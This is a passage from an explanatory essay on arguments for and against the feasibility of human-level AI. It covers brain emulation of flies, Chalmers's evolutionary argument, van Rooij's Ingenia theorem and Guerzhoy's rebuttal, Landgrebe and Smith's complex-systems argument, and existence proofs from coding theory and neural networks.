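But a map alone is not enough to build a working model, because it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong they are, how quickly they act or how they change with learning. The fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 fills these gaps crudely. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron has the same threshold and timing, and that the strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the researchers chose by trial and error. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it should. They then tested the model's predictions on living flies by activating the neurons it had picked out. Some predictions matched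 and some did not, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian account of the work.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual insect walking, grooming and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain code was based on Shiu's model, and that Eon had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. Eon planned to emulate a mouse within two years. When the male fly's connectome came out, hobbyists connected it to video games, and Mineault examined how the demos worked. One demo's creator admitted that the fly had overlearned a single music track and hardly used what it saw. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into action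 remains a research problem.

The worm is the strongest reason for caution. Nobody has a complete emulation of it, though it has only 302 neurons and researchers have had its wiring for 40 years, so neither size nor money explains the failure. Models can reproduce some of its behaviours, but the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons at once. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons together, and nobody has recorded all the signals. In mice, the most recorded at once is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording a whole mammalian brain in this way. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from small animals how structure determines function, then apply the rules to maps of larger brains. They don't know which details matter, and hormones or non-neuronal cells may be essential.

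Large simulations already exist, but they replace missing data with guesses. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, far more than anyone has mapped in a mouse. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The model wasn't a copy of a human brain, because the researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual neurons, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

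Asimov Press nonetheless expects a human brain to run on a computer within a few decades. Researchers at Stanford hope to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on data collected over five years, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the project's feasibility and usefulness. Chalmers's premise 2 looks more plausible than it did in 2010, at least for "within centuries". Shorter deadlines depend on whether anyone can work out how neurons behave from how they look, which is still unknown.

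### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also gives an argument that does not involve copying anything:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Engineers have foresight and evolution does not, so they ought to reach human-level intelligence faster than evolution did. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

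Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. One is that engineers could produce human-level AI by rerunning evolution on a computer. The other is that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, the problem can't be terribly difficult, so engineers will solve it somehow.

One estimate of the computing power needed to rerun evolution starts with about 10¹⁹ insects. Giving each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴ neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover other animals makes 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, in a single year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed each neuron is. The estimate's starting figures put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ operations a second. Ordinary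 computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take 100 years to reach 10³¹ and 188 years to reach 10⁴⁴.

Engineers who tried to rerun evolution on computers could take shortcuts. Much of natural selection acts on things like immune systems, and it often selects against intelligence because big brains use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom say shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and that nobody knows which. A rerun could therefore be feasible or hopeless.

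The argument that human-level AI can't be terribly difficult because evolution produced human intelligence doesn't require enough computing power to simulate evolution. But it must assume that engineers are good at finding clever solutions, and someone optimistic enough about engineers would already expect them to succeed without the evidence from evolution.

Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Our own existence may be no evidence for this, because of an *observation selection effect*. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had evolved.

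Whether it does depends on an unsettled dispute about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a God who tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that there are many people. This evidence favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the evidence from the room number and leaves the probability of heads at ½.

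The self-indication assumption supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are vastly more observers like us, so under this assumption our existence favours that view so strongly that hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh it. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Many people will see that as a reason to reject the assumption.

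Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, but other facts are. Octopuses have memory and use tools, and our last common ancestor with them was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved their cleverness separately. A selection effect guarantees that each necessary step occurred among our own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that anything similar happened elsewhere. These cases therefore suggest that a simple nervous system can evolve into that of a fairly clever animal without freakish luck. They don't show the same for the origin of the nervous system, which evolved only once, or for the progression from clever animals to human-level intelligence.

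Timing gives another clue. Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and considered only those who succeed. Even a lock that takes a million years to pick on average will have taken them something like 15 minutes, because anyone slower ran out of time. The hard locks all seem to take about as long as each other, and about as long as the time left over at the end. If many hard locks had to fit into the hour, little time would be left.

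Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. If evolving intelligence requires n hard steps, each unlikely to happen in the time available, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it evolves as early as it did on Earth is therefore (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. That is 80% for one hard step, about 20% for seven, and one in three billion for a hundred. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

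So evolution probably did not need hundreds of improbable steps to produce intelligence, though it may have needed a few, and any one of those could be arbitrarily unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the argument from evolution should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible. The argument doesn't establish when it could be built. A step that was easy for evolution may have taken millions of years, and the argument has to assume how much faster engineers would be.

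### What the arguments imply about method

Only the argument from brain emulation includes a route to human-level AI. Its supporters can list the steps, and anyone can track the cost of mapping a neuron or the share of a brain that researchers can record. Forecasts can be based on these numbers, though they could be badly wrong. The argument from evolution points to a search by variation and selection, which would need more resources than anyone could supply without enormous shortcuts, and it leaves open whether engineers should search that way at all. The argument from physics includes no method, because the principle of universality doesn't help anyone find the right program.

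Chalmers acknowledged that his arguments do not show how AI will first arrive. Besides emulation and artificial evolution, he listed machine learning and writing the program by hand, which he thought unlikely to succeed. Large language models come from machine learning, and none of these arguments is specifically about that route. If brain emulation stalled, that would not be evidence that language models will stall, and a perfect emulation of a fly's brain would not show that language models can reach human level.

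## Claimed proofs that human-level AI cannot be built

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was impatient with arguments about what is possible in principle. In a 2005 reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, he wrote that flying pigs are possible in principle too, and that "possible in principle bakes no bread". Someone can accept that the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate, and still doubt that people will ever build a human-level AI. Some critics have gone further and tried to prove that people can't build one.

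### The Ingenia theorem

The most mathematical attempt at a proof is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in the mathematical sense, but they deny that anyone could find it by learning from examples of human behaviour.

The claimed proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions so that the task is as easy as possible. Each of Ingenia's training examples pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or bias. Ingenia can use any machine-learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

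They call the task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in s. Ingenia has room for a program of at most K bits, and needs to find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

In words, A has to do something human slightly more often than if it picked behaviours at random. The method needs to find such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

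Suppose a situation takes 10,000 bits to describe, or roughly 200 words of text, and there are two possible behaviours, one of them human. Random choice is right half the time. Ingenia could succeed with a program that is right 50.01% of the time, produced by a method that fails in 9,999 out of 10,000 attempts.

According to the Ingenia theorem, no efficient method can do even this. The theorem concerns the computation needed to find a rule that fits the examples, which Valiant's theorem left out.

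### How the proof works

Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve a problem that theorists already believe to be hopeless. This problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, has nothing to do with people. Someone supplies random examples, each consisting of an n-bit string and a label, 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

1. An efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
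2. No program of at most k bits, efficient or not, predicts the labels noticeably better than tossing a coin.

The task is to say which. For strings of 10,000 bits, "noticeably" can mean by more than about one part in 10³⁰.

The two cases are very different, but they can be hard to tell apart, because labels produced by a short program can look exactly like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the program. Good encryption relies on this. To show that the problem is hard, van Rooij and colleagues rely on Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), which settled a long-standing question by proving that learning efficient programs is *NP-hard*. This means that an efficient method for learning them could be used, with the help of random numbers, to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

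Now suppose that some efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning. We could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, and let M learn from the examples.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

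If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly produce a useful one eventually. Even if each attempt has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that 100,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000. If no good program exists, every program M produces will fail the tests. The number of attempts and tests grows only as a power of n, so the procedure would be efficient. It would also solve an NP-hard problem, which few theorists think any efficient procedure can do. The proof's conclusion is therefore that M does not exist.

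### Impressive systems as "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call today's impressive systems "decoys". They argue that because developers either use a fast method or cut a slow one short, the resulting system must be wrong in a vast number of situations, however good it looks. AI seems human-like in lax tests but not in strict ones, which they say the theorem would lead us to expect.

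The paper extends the argument to single abilities, such as language and reasoning, because people use these in an unlimited range of situations. It also argues that a mind cannot be built efficiently piece by piece, because an efficient way to make the pieces and fit them together would be an efficient way to make the whole.

The theorem sets a far lower standard than the careful tests that systems often fail even when they do well in casual conversation. According to the figures Block used, only about one in 10¹⁵ grammatical 20-word sentences makes sense, so a machine that picked sentences at random would almost never say anything sensible. A language model usually does say something sensible, and it seems to meet the theorem's standard easily on the questions people ordinarily ask it.

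A program can also be "wrong in exponentially many situations" and still handle most situations correctly. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible situations of 1,000 bits, so a program that handled 99% of them correctly would still be wrong in about 10²⁹⁹.

Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that today's AI handles only fairly simple situations, and that the theorem concerns what happens as n grows. That is a fair reading of the theorem, but NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how complicated a situation has to be before the computation becomes infeasible, or whether people ever face situations that complicated.

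### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a more basic problem. The symbol 𝒟, which stands for the source of the examples, changes meaning during the argument. It refers to human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, but to whatever data come with Perfect-vs-Chance in the reduction.

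The proof therefore applies only to a method that can learn from any source. A method that learned only human behaviour might be useless on labels that look like coin tosses. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction, and the proof does not rule out such a method. Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient process can generate. Theorists have known roughly this since Valiant's work in 1984.

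According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, van Rooij presented the result in a talk as needing no additional assumptions about the class of models. This is correct, but the result relies on a questionable assumption about the data.

Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by what they contain. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, every step works just as well, and we seem to have proved that nobody can train a computer to classify ImageNet. Researchers trained a neural network to do this well in 2012.

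Guerzhoy adds the example of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The same proof would imply that this task is unlearnable, yet a program can do it for pictures of any size by adding up the pixels. A defender might say that ImageNet is a small, fixed task, or even that researchers somehow succeeded at an intractable one, but neither reply works for the brightness example.

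Human behaviour is full of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, so a learner can ignore any pattern that breaks them. Learning systems also have built-in tendencies, called *inductive biases*, to try some patterns before others. The network that did well on ImageNet looks for the same small shapes in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. No bias is best for every problem, but a good model exists for any particular computable problem. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find the right biases for human-level AI, but a proof of impossibility would have to show that they can't find them.

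### Worst-case and actual difficulty

When theorists call a problem hard, they usually mean that no efficient method solves every case of it, so the case someone has to solve may still be easy. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together.

A host is drawing up a guest list. Ann or Bob must come, Ann will come only if Cara does, and Bob and Cara refuse to meet. If Ann comes, Cara must come too, so Bob must stay away, and all the conditions are met. Each condition involves only two people, so once the host decides about one of them, the condition either already holds or determines whether the other comes. If inviting Ann leads to a contradiction, the host can start again without her, and if that fails too, no guest list works. This version of the problem, called 2-SAT, is easy even for thousands of guests.

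If at least one of Ann, Bob and Cara must come, leaving Ann out no longer determines whether Bob or Cara comes. The host has to guess again, and the number of combinations to try can double with each guess. With 100 guests there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible guest lists. Nobody has found an efficient method that works for every set of three-person conditions, and most theorists think there isn't one. But it would be a mistake to tell a host with only two-person conditions that the task is hopeless because satisfiability is hard in general. Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and colleagues make the same mistake about human behaviour.

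Protein folding may be another example. Predicting the shape of an arbitrary chain of amino acids is hard in the worst case, but the AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of natural proteins well. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that evolution kept only proteins that fold reliably, and so found a tractable subset of an intractable problem.

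Similarly, if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can always find a mathematical proof of a given length when one exists. Yet in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a method that was guaranteed to succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody can call AGI inevitable without such a method. They are right about "inevitable", and Guerzhoy agrees that no one has proved it, but something can happen, and even be likely, without a guarantee.

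### Can the theorem be rescued?

One argument is that people can follow almost any set of instructions, including those for a good encryption method, so human behaviour would contain some patterns that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper to do the encryption, and that the pattern may become easy to learn if the examples include what they write down along the way. If the examples leave out a secret key, the encrypted message can't be predicted, but another person couldn't predict it either, so this has little to do with intelligence.

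Van Rooij has stressed that the data in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows much that no person would say or do.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper. That year van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the claim that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. They did not cite Guerzhoy, and they do not seem to have answered him elsewhere. A footnote allows that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", but the proof does not treat such tasks differently from general ones, so the footnote does not resolve the ImageNet problem.

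Even a repaired theorem would rule out only one route to human-level AI. Van Rooij and colleagues write that Ingenia may use any means, but the method in their proof receives only examples of behaviour. Someone who copies the wiring of a brain has other information, as does a developer who uses reinforcement training, which supplies scores as well as examples. The theorem also concerns behaving as people do, but a machine could do people's work well in ways that no person would.

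### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is meant to cover every machine, however it is built. They set it out in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in October 2026. They argue that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence because it comes from a *complex system*. By this they mean a system that never settles into equilibrium, responds differently in different contexts, and evolves in ways that change what it can do.

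The argument centers on *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, the average is about 3.5 whether you roll one die a thousand times or a thousand dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin flip determines whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The two multipliers average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win followed by a loss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so their wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

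If everyone starts with $100, the expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average. The average alone is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen to any particular player.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar weakness. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, and the theory guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same source. They argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of situations, so no sample of the past can be adequate, and good test results don't guarantee good results in the future.

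This is a real difficulty, and developers know it well, but lacking a guarantee of success does not make failure certain. Non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model. The gamble is non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, so the argument depends on their further claim that the right models of such systems "cannot be obtained".

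They concede that simulating a brain may be possible in principle, and they do not say that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we had the equations and the starting state. Their objection is that nobody could find out the quantum state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles. So although they call AGI "mathematically impossible", they actually dispute whether people could ever build it. Deutsch's principle can't refute that claim about feasibility.

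They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not help, because it would follow a single path and could not predict an open-ended environment. But each person also follows a single path and cannot predict the world very well. If the simulation responded to events as the original person would, it would already be a human-level AI.

### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the book. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs its argument, which in outline runs:

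1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

Rapaport thinks premise 3 confuses two meanings of "impossible". The word may mean that we don't know how to model such systems, or that there could never be a way. Landgrebe and Smith assert that there could never be a way, but their evidence is only that we don't know of one. They survey the known types of model and find that none fits. They accept that mathematicians will invent new types, but insist that the necessary revolution will never come, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He also notes that the specialists they cite on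 complex systems, Stefan Thurner and colleagues, describe such systems as algorithmic and reject the idea that no one can understand them.

The book offers Turing's halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable argument about models of the brain. Suppose some program could always tell whether any given program will eventually stop. We could then write a second program that runs the first one on the second's own code and does the opposite of whatever the first predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so the first program can't exist. Turing's proof covers every program that anyone could write.

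Premise 2 is weaker still. Like Zanichelli and colleagues, Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system from simulating it, and simulation only requires getting the same results. An AI that does what people do needs only the results. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. The results don't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable.

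People have often gotten results without a model of the underlying system. Sailors, for example, had tables that predicted the tides long before anyone could explain tides by the Moon's gravity. Van Rooij and Guest use this example to show that a good prediction is not an explanation. They are right, but it follows that someone who only wants the prediction may not need the explanation. Landgrebe and Smith could object that human conversation, unlike the tides, is not regular.

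The book's claims about conversation, however, have fared worst. It argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network that replies appropriately to any conversation as a whole. A year later, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably does this. He doubted that it understands anything, and he expected human-level AI to need other methods as well. ChatGPT's developers had no model of the brain. They trained a network on text, and it learned an imperfect way of continuing a conversation.

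Landgrebe and Smith now call language models partial models of a complex system and question the evidence that they are anything more. They cite an audit in which OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't show that models lack the ability being tested.

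Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences that do not appear in their training data. Some results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with this. In July, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Several mathematicians have since verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample could hardly have been in the training data, since no one is known to have found it before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics, unlike everyday life, has strict rules, but that position, though more defensible, is narrower than the one they took.

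They conclude that human-level AI cannot be built, but their evidence only covers particular ways of building it. If they are right about the equations, nobody will simulate a brain particle by particle. A cruder emulation might still work, and so might a system that doesn't resemble a brain.

### What a proof would need

The book likens AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Perpetual motion really has been ruled out, because energy is conserved whatever the machine's design. Few arguments against AI rule out every design. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts claims about human-level language into five types: that no computer could produce it, that producing it would take too much computing, that language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data, that they can't represent it, and that it isn't computation at all. He finds that a surprising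 number of the arguments come down to the claim about learning, which concerns only one route to human-level language.

A proof that ruled out human-level AI itself would have to meet six conditions:

1. It defines the target by what the system can do, and sets a standard that people themselves meet. If the standard is perfect prediction, human beings fail it too.
2. It covers every method, including those that nobody has thought of. Showing that known methods fail is not enough.
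3. It uses facts about the tasks that people actually do. A result about the hardest conceivable tasks may not apply to them.
4. If the argument is about cost, it estimates the cost for tasks of realistic size. A growth rate doesn't show whether the task in hand is affordable.
5. It is consistent with the existence of people. Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process could efficiently produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. An observation selection effect would make the unlikely event less absurd, but a proof would have to defend that explanation.
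6. It states its assumptions, including any about the hardware. Many arguments about cost rely on P ≠ NP, which was still unproven when Guerzhoy wrote in 2026. And a proof about ordinary computers would leave open the kind of device that Chalmers suggested in reply to Penrose, which uses whatever physical processes the brain uses.

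## Knowing that something can be done without knowing how

Even with a flawless argument that human-level AI is possible, engineers would still have to work out how to build it. An *existence proof* is evidence that something can exist or be done. The brain is an existence proof for human-level intelligence, as the Sun is for fusion. Some existence proofs include instructions and others don't, so some are much more useful to a builder. Older cases from engineering and mathematics show what people have done with such proofs.

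### Shannon's theorem

Noise corrupts part of what people send over any telephone line or radio link. A code adds extra symbols to a message so the receiver can correct errors. Suppose a line carries 1,000 bits a second and noise flips 1% of them at random. If the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, only about one bit in 3,400 comes out wrong, but the line now delivers just 333 bits of message a second. More repetition makes errors rarer but slows the message further, so reaching nearly perfect accuracy this way requires a speed of nearly zero.

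In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that it doesn't. Every channel has a capacity, C. At any rate below C, some code makes errors as rare as the user likes, and at any rate above C, no code does. For a line that flips a fraction p of its bits,

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 1%, C is 0.919, so the line could deliver almost 919 bits of message a second with hardly any errors.

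Shannon proved this by choosing codes at random. For the same line, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Give each possible message its own random string of n bits. If the code delivers R bits of message for each bit sent, there are 2^(Rn) messages.
2. The receiver gets a string in which about 1% of the bits are wrong. Only about 2^(0.081n) of the 2ⁿ possible strings are close enough to be what the sender plausibly sent.
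3. The chance that one of these belongs to a wrong message is about 2^(Rn) × 2^(0.081n) / 2ⁿ, which equals 2^(−(0.919 − R)n).
4. If R is below 0.919, this chance shrinks towards zero as n grows.
5. The result is an average over all random codes, so at least one code does that well.

Nearly all randomly chosen codes are good, so anyone could make a good one by tossing a coin. But nobody could use it, because the receiver would have to search a list of every possible message, and with R = 0.9 and strings of 100,000 bits there are 2^90,000 of them. Shannon acknowledged that following the method of his proof was generally impractical. Engineers needed a code random enough to perform well and orderly enough to decode quickly, and his theorem did not guarantee that one existed.

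### The search for a usable code

Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, describe the roughly 50-year search for codes that approach Shannon's limit. They measure how much more signal power each code needs than Shannon's theorem requires, in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about a factor of two.

For the first couple of decades, most researchers designed codes with algebra. They tried to make every pair of coded messages differ in as many places as possible, which guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors. This produced useful codes, but approaching the limit turned out to require a different method. In 1966 Forney proved that codes with polynomial-time decoding exist at every rate below capacity. This second existence proof was closer to what engineers wanted, but the codes they could run in practice were still well short of the limit.

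At a workshop in Florida in 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. Irwin Jacobs, who later ran one of the main coding companies, stood up with a small chip in his hand and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney think Weldon was right about algebraic codes and Jacobs was right about chips, which were about a million times faster by 2006.

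The breakthrough came from Claude Berrou, a professor of chip design in France who was outside the field's mainstream. He was studying how to build a particular decoder in silicon when he wondered whether running it repeatedly would help. In 1993 he and two colleagues presented *turbo codes*. The sender encodes a message twice, once in its original order and once scrambled. Two decoders then estimate how likely each bit is to be a 1. Each passes only its new information to the other, and they repeat this until the estimates settle. The scrambling supplies the randomness, and each half is simple enough to decode quickly. The code came within 0.7 dB of the limit and took about as much decoding effort as the code NASA was using. Many experts assumed that Berrou's team "must have made a 3 dB error", but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

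A route to the limit had been in print for three decades. In the early 1960s, Robert Gallager designed *low-density parity-check codes* for his doctoral thesis at MIT. Each check in such a code requires that an even number of bits in a small set be 1s. Gallager's decoder also passed probabilities back and forth between the bits and the checks. People set the codes aside in the 1960s and 1970s because they were far too demanding for the electronics of the time. Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why coding researchers went on ignoring them until the mid-1990s, when David MacKay and Daniel Spielman, whose backgrounds were in physics and computer science, rediscovered them. Researchers then only had to let some bits take part in more checks than others to get very close to the limit.

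| Method | Gap to Shannon's limit | Extra power needed |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 7.8 dB | 500% |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 78% |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 17% |
| Improved Gallager code, in simulation | 0.040 dB | 0.9% |
| Improved Gallager code, in theory, at unlimited length | 0.0045 dB | 0.1% |

The theorem came in 1948, a workable design in the early 1960s, and general recognition of that design in the 1990s. Someone who surveyed the field in 1985 might have seen no route to the limit because most researchers had forgotten the design. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) still warns that a code engineers can implement isn't necessarily practical.

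### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

People who argue that neural networks can do anything the brain does sometimes appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. It concerns a network with one layer of k hidden units between its input and its output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed curve σ, and the output is a weighted sum of the results:

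g(x) = V · σ(Wx + b)

Here W, b and V hold the network's adjustable numbers, or weights. Suppose that σ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, there are a number k and weights W, b and V for which

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the set.

For example, suppose there is a single input and σ is a steep step. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a narrow bump, and enough bumps of the right heights will approximate any continuous curve. But we have to know the curve to choose the heights. The theorem also sets no limit on k, the number of units, so the network might need more units than anyone could build.

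Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem proves only that the right weights exist, not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. This is correct even if one rejects their claim that human-level AI is impossible. They also concede that the theorem shows that the bottleneck is not what networks can represent.

We can know that a network can represent a rule without knowing how to train it to learn that rule. For example, someone secretly chooses 50 of 100 switches, and a light comes on whenever an odd number of the chosen switches are on. A network with 50 hidden units can represent this rule. But training improves a network by small steps that each have to reduce its errors. Over random settings of the switches, a rule that uses 49 of the right 50 is right about the light exactly half the time, no better than chance. The errors therefore give almost no indication of which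 steps lead toward the right rule, and there are about 10³⁰ possible sets of switches to try.

School algebra solves the puzzle easily, however. Each observation of the light gives one equation about which switches belong to the set, and a little over 100 observations are usually enough to solve for all of them. This finds the rule in a fraction of a second, whereas the usual training method is very unlikely to find weights that compute it, even though such weights exist.

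Most tasks that people want networks to learn are easier than this one, because a partly correct answer earns partial credit. Language models are good evidence that training can find useful weights for a very wide range of tasks. But that evidence comes from training the models, and nobody could have deduced the same conclusion from the theorem.

Cognitive scientists have run into the same gap when explaining how people make decisions. According to one theory, people rely on a "toolbox" of simple rules, such as expecting the more famous tennis player to win. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) models each rule as an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action. A person goes down the list and takes the action paired with the first cue that applies, or a default action if none does. Another list of the same kind determines which rule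 the person uses.

Finding a good list may take a great deal of effort, even though using one takes almost none. With 20 possible cues and two possible actions, there are already more than 10³⁰ lists. A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, as the switches show, but Rich and colleagues prove that no practical process, whether evolution, learning or a mixture, can be guaranteed to find even an adequate toolbox for every environment their model allows. They tried several assumptions that might have made the search easier, including that the toolbox evolved along with its environment, and none removed the problem.

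They conclude only that the origin of such a toolbox needs more explanation than "we adapted", not that people lack one. Iris van Rooij co-wrote the paper, and Guerzhoy's objection to her later theorem on AI may apply here too, since the environments people live in could be easier than the hardest ones in the proof.

### Birds and the Wright brothers

Birds show that something heavier than air can fly, but the American astronomer Simon Newcomb denied that this settled whether people could. He argued this in *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article from September 1901, and again in an October 1903 essay that he later reworked for his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

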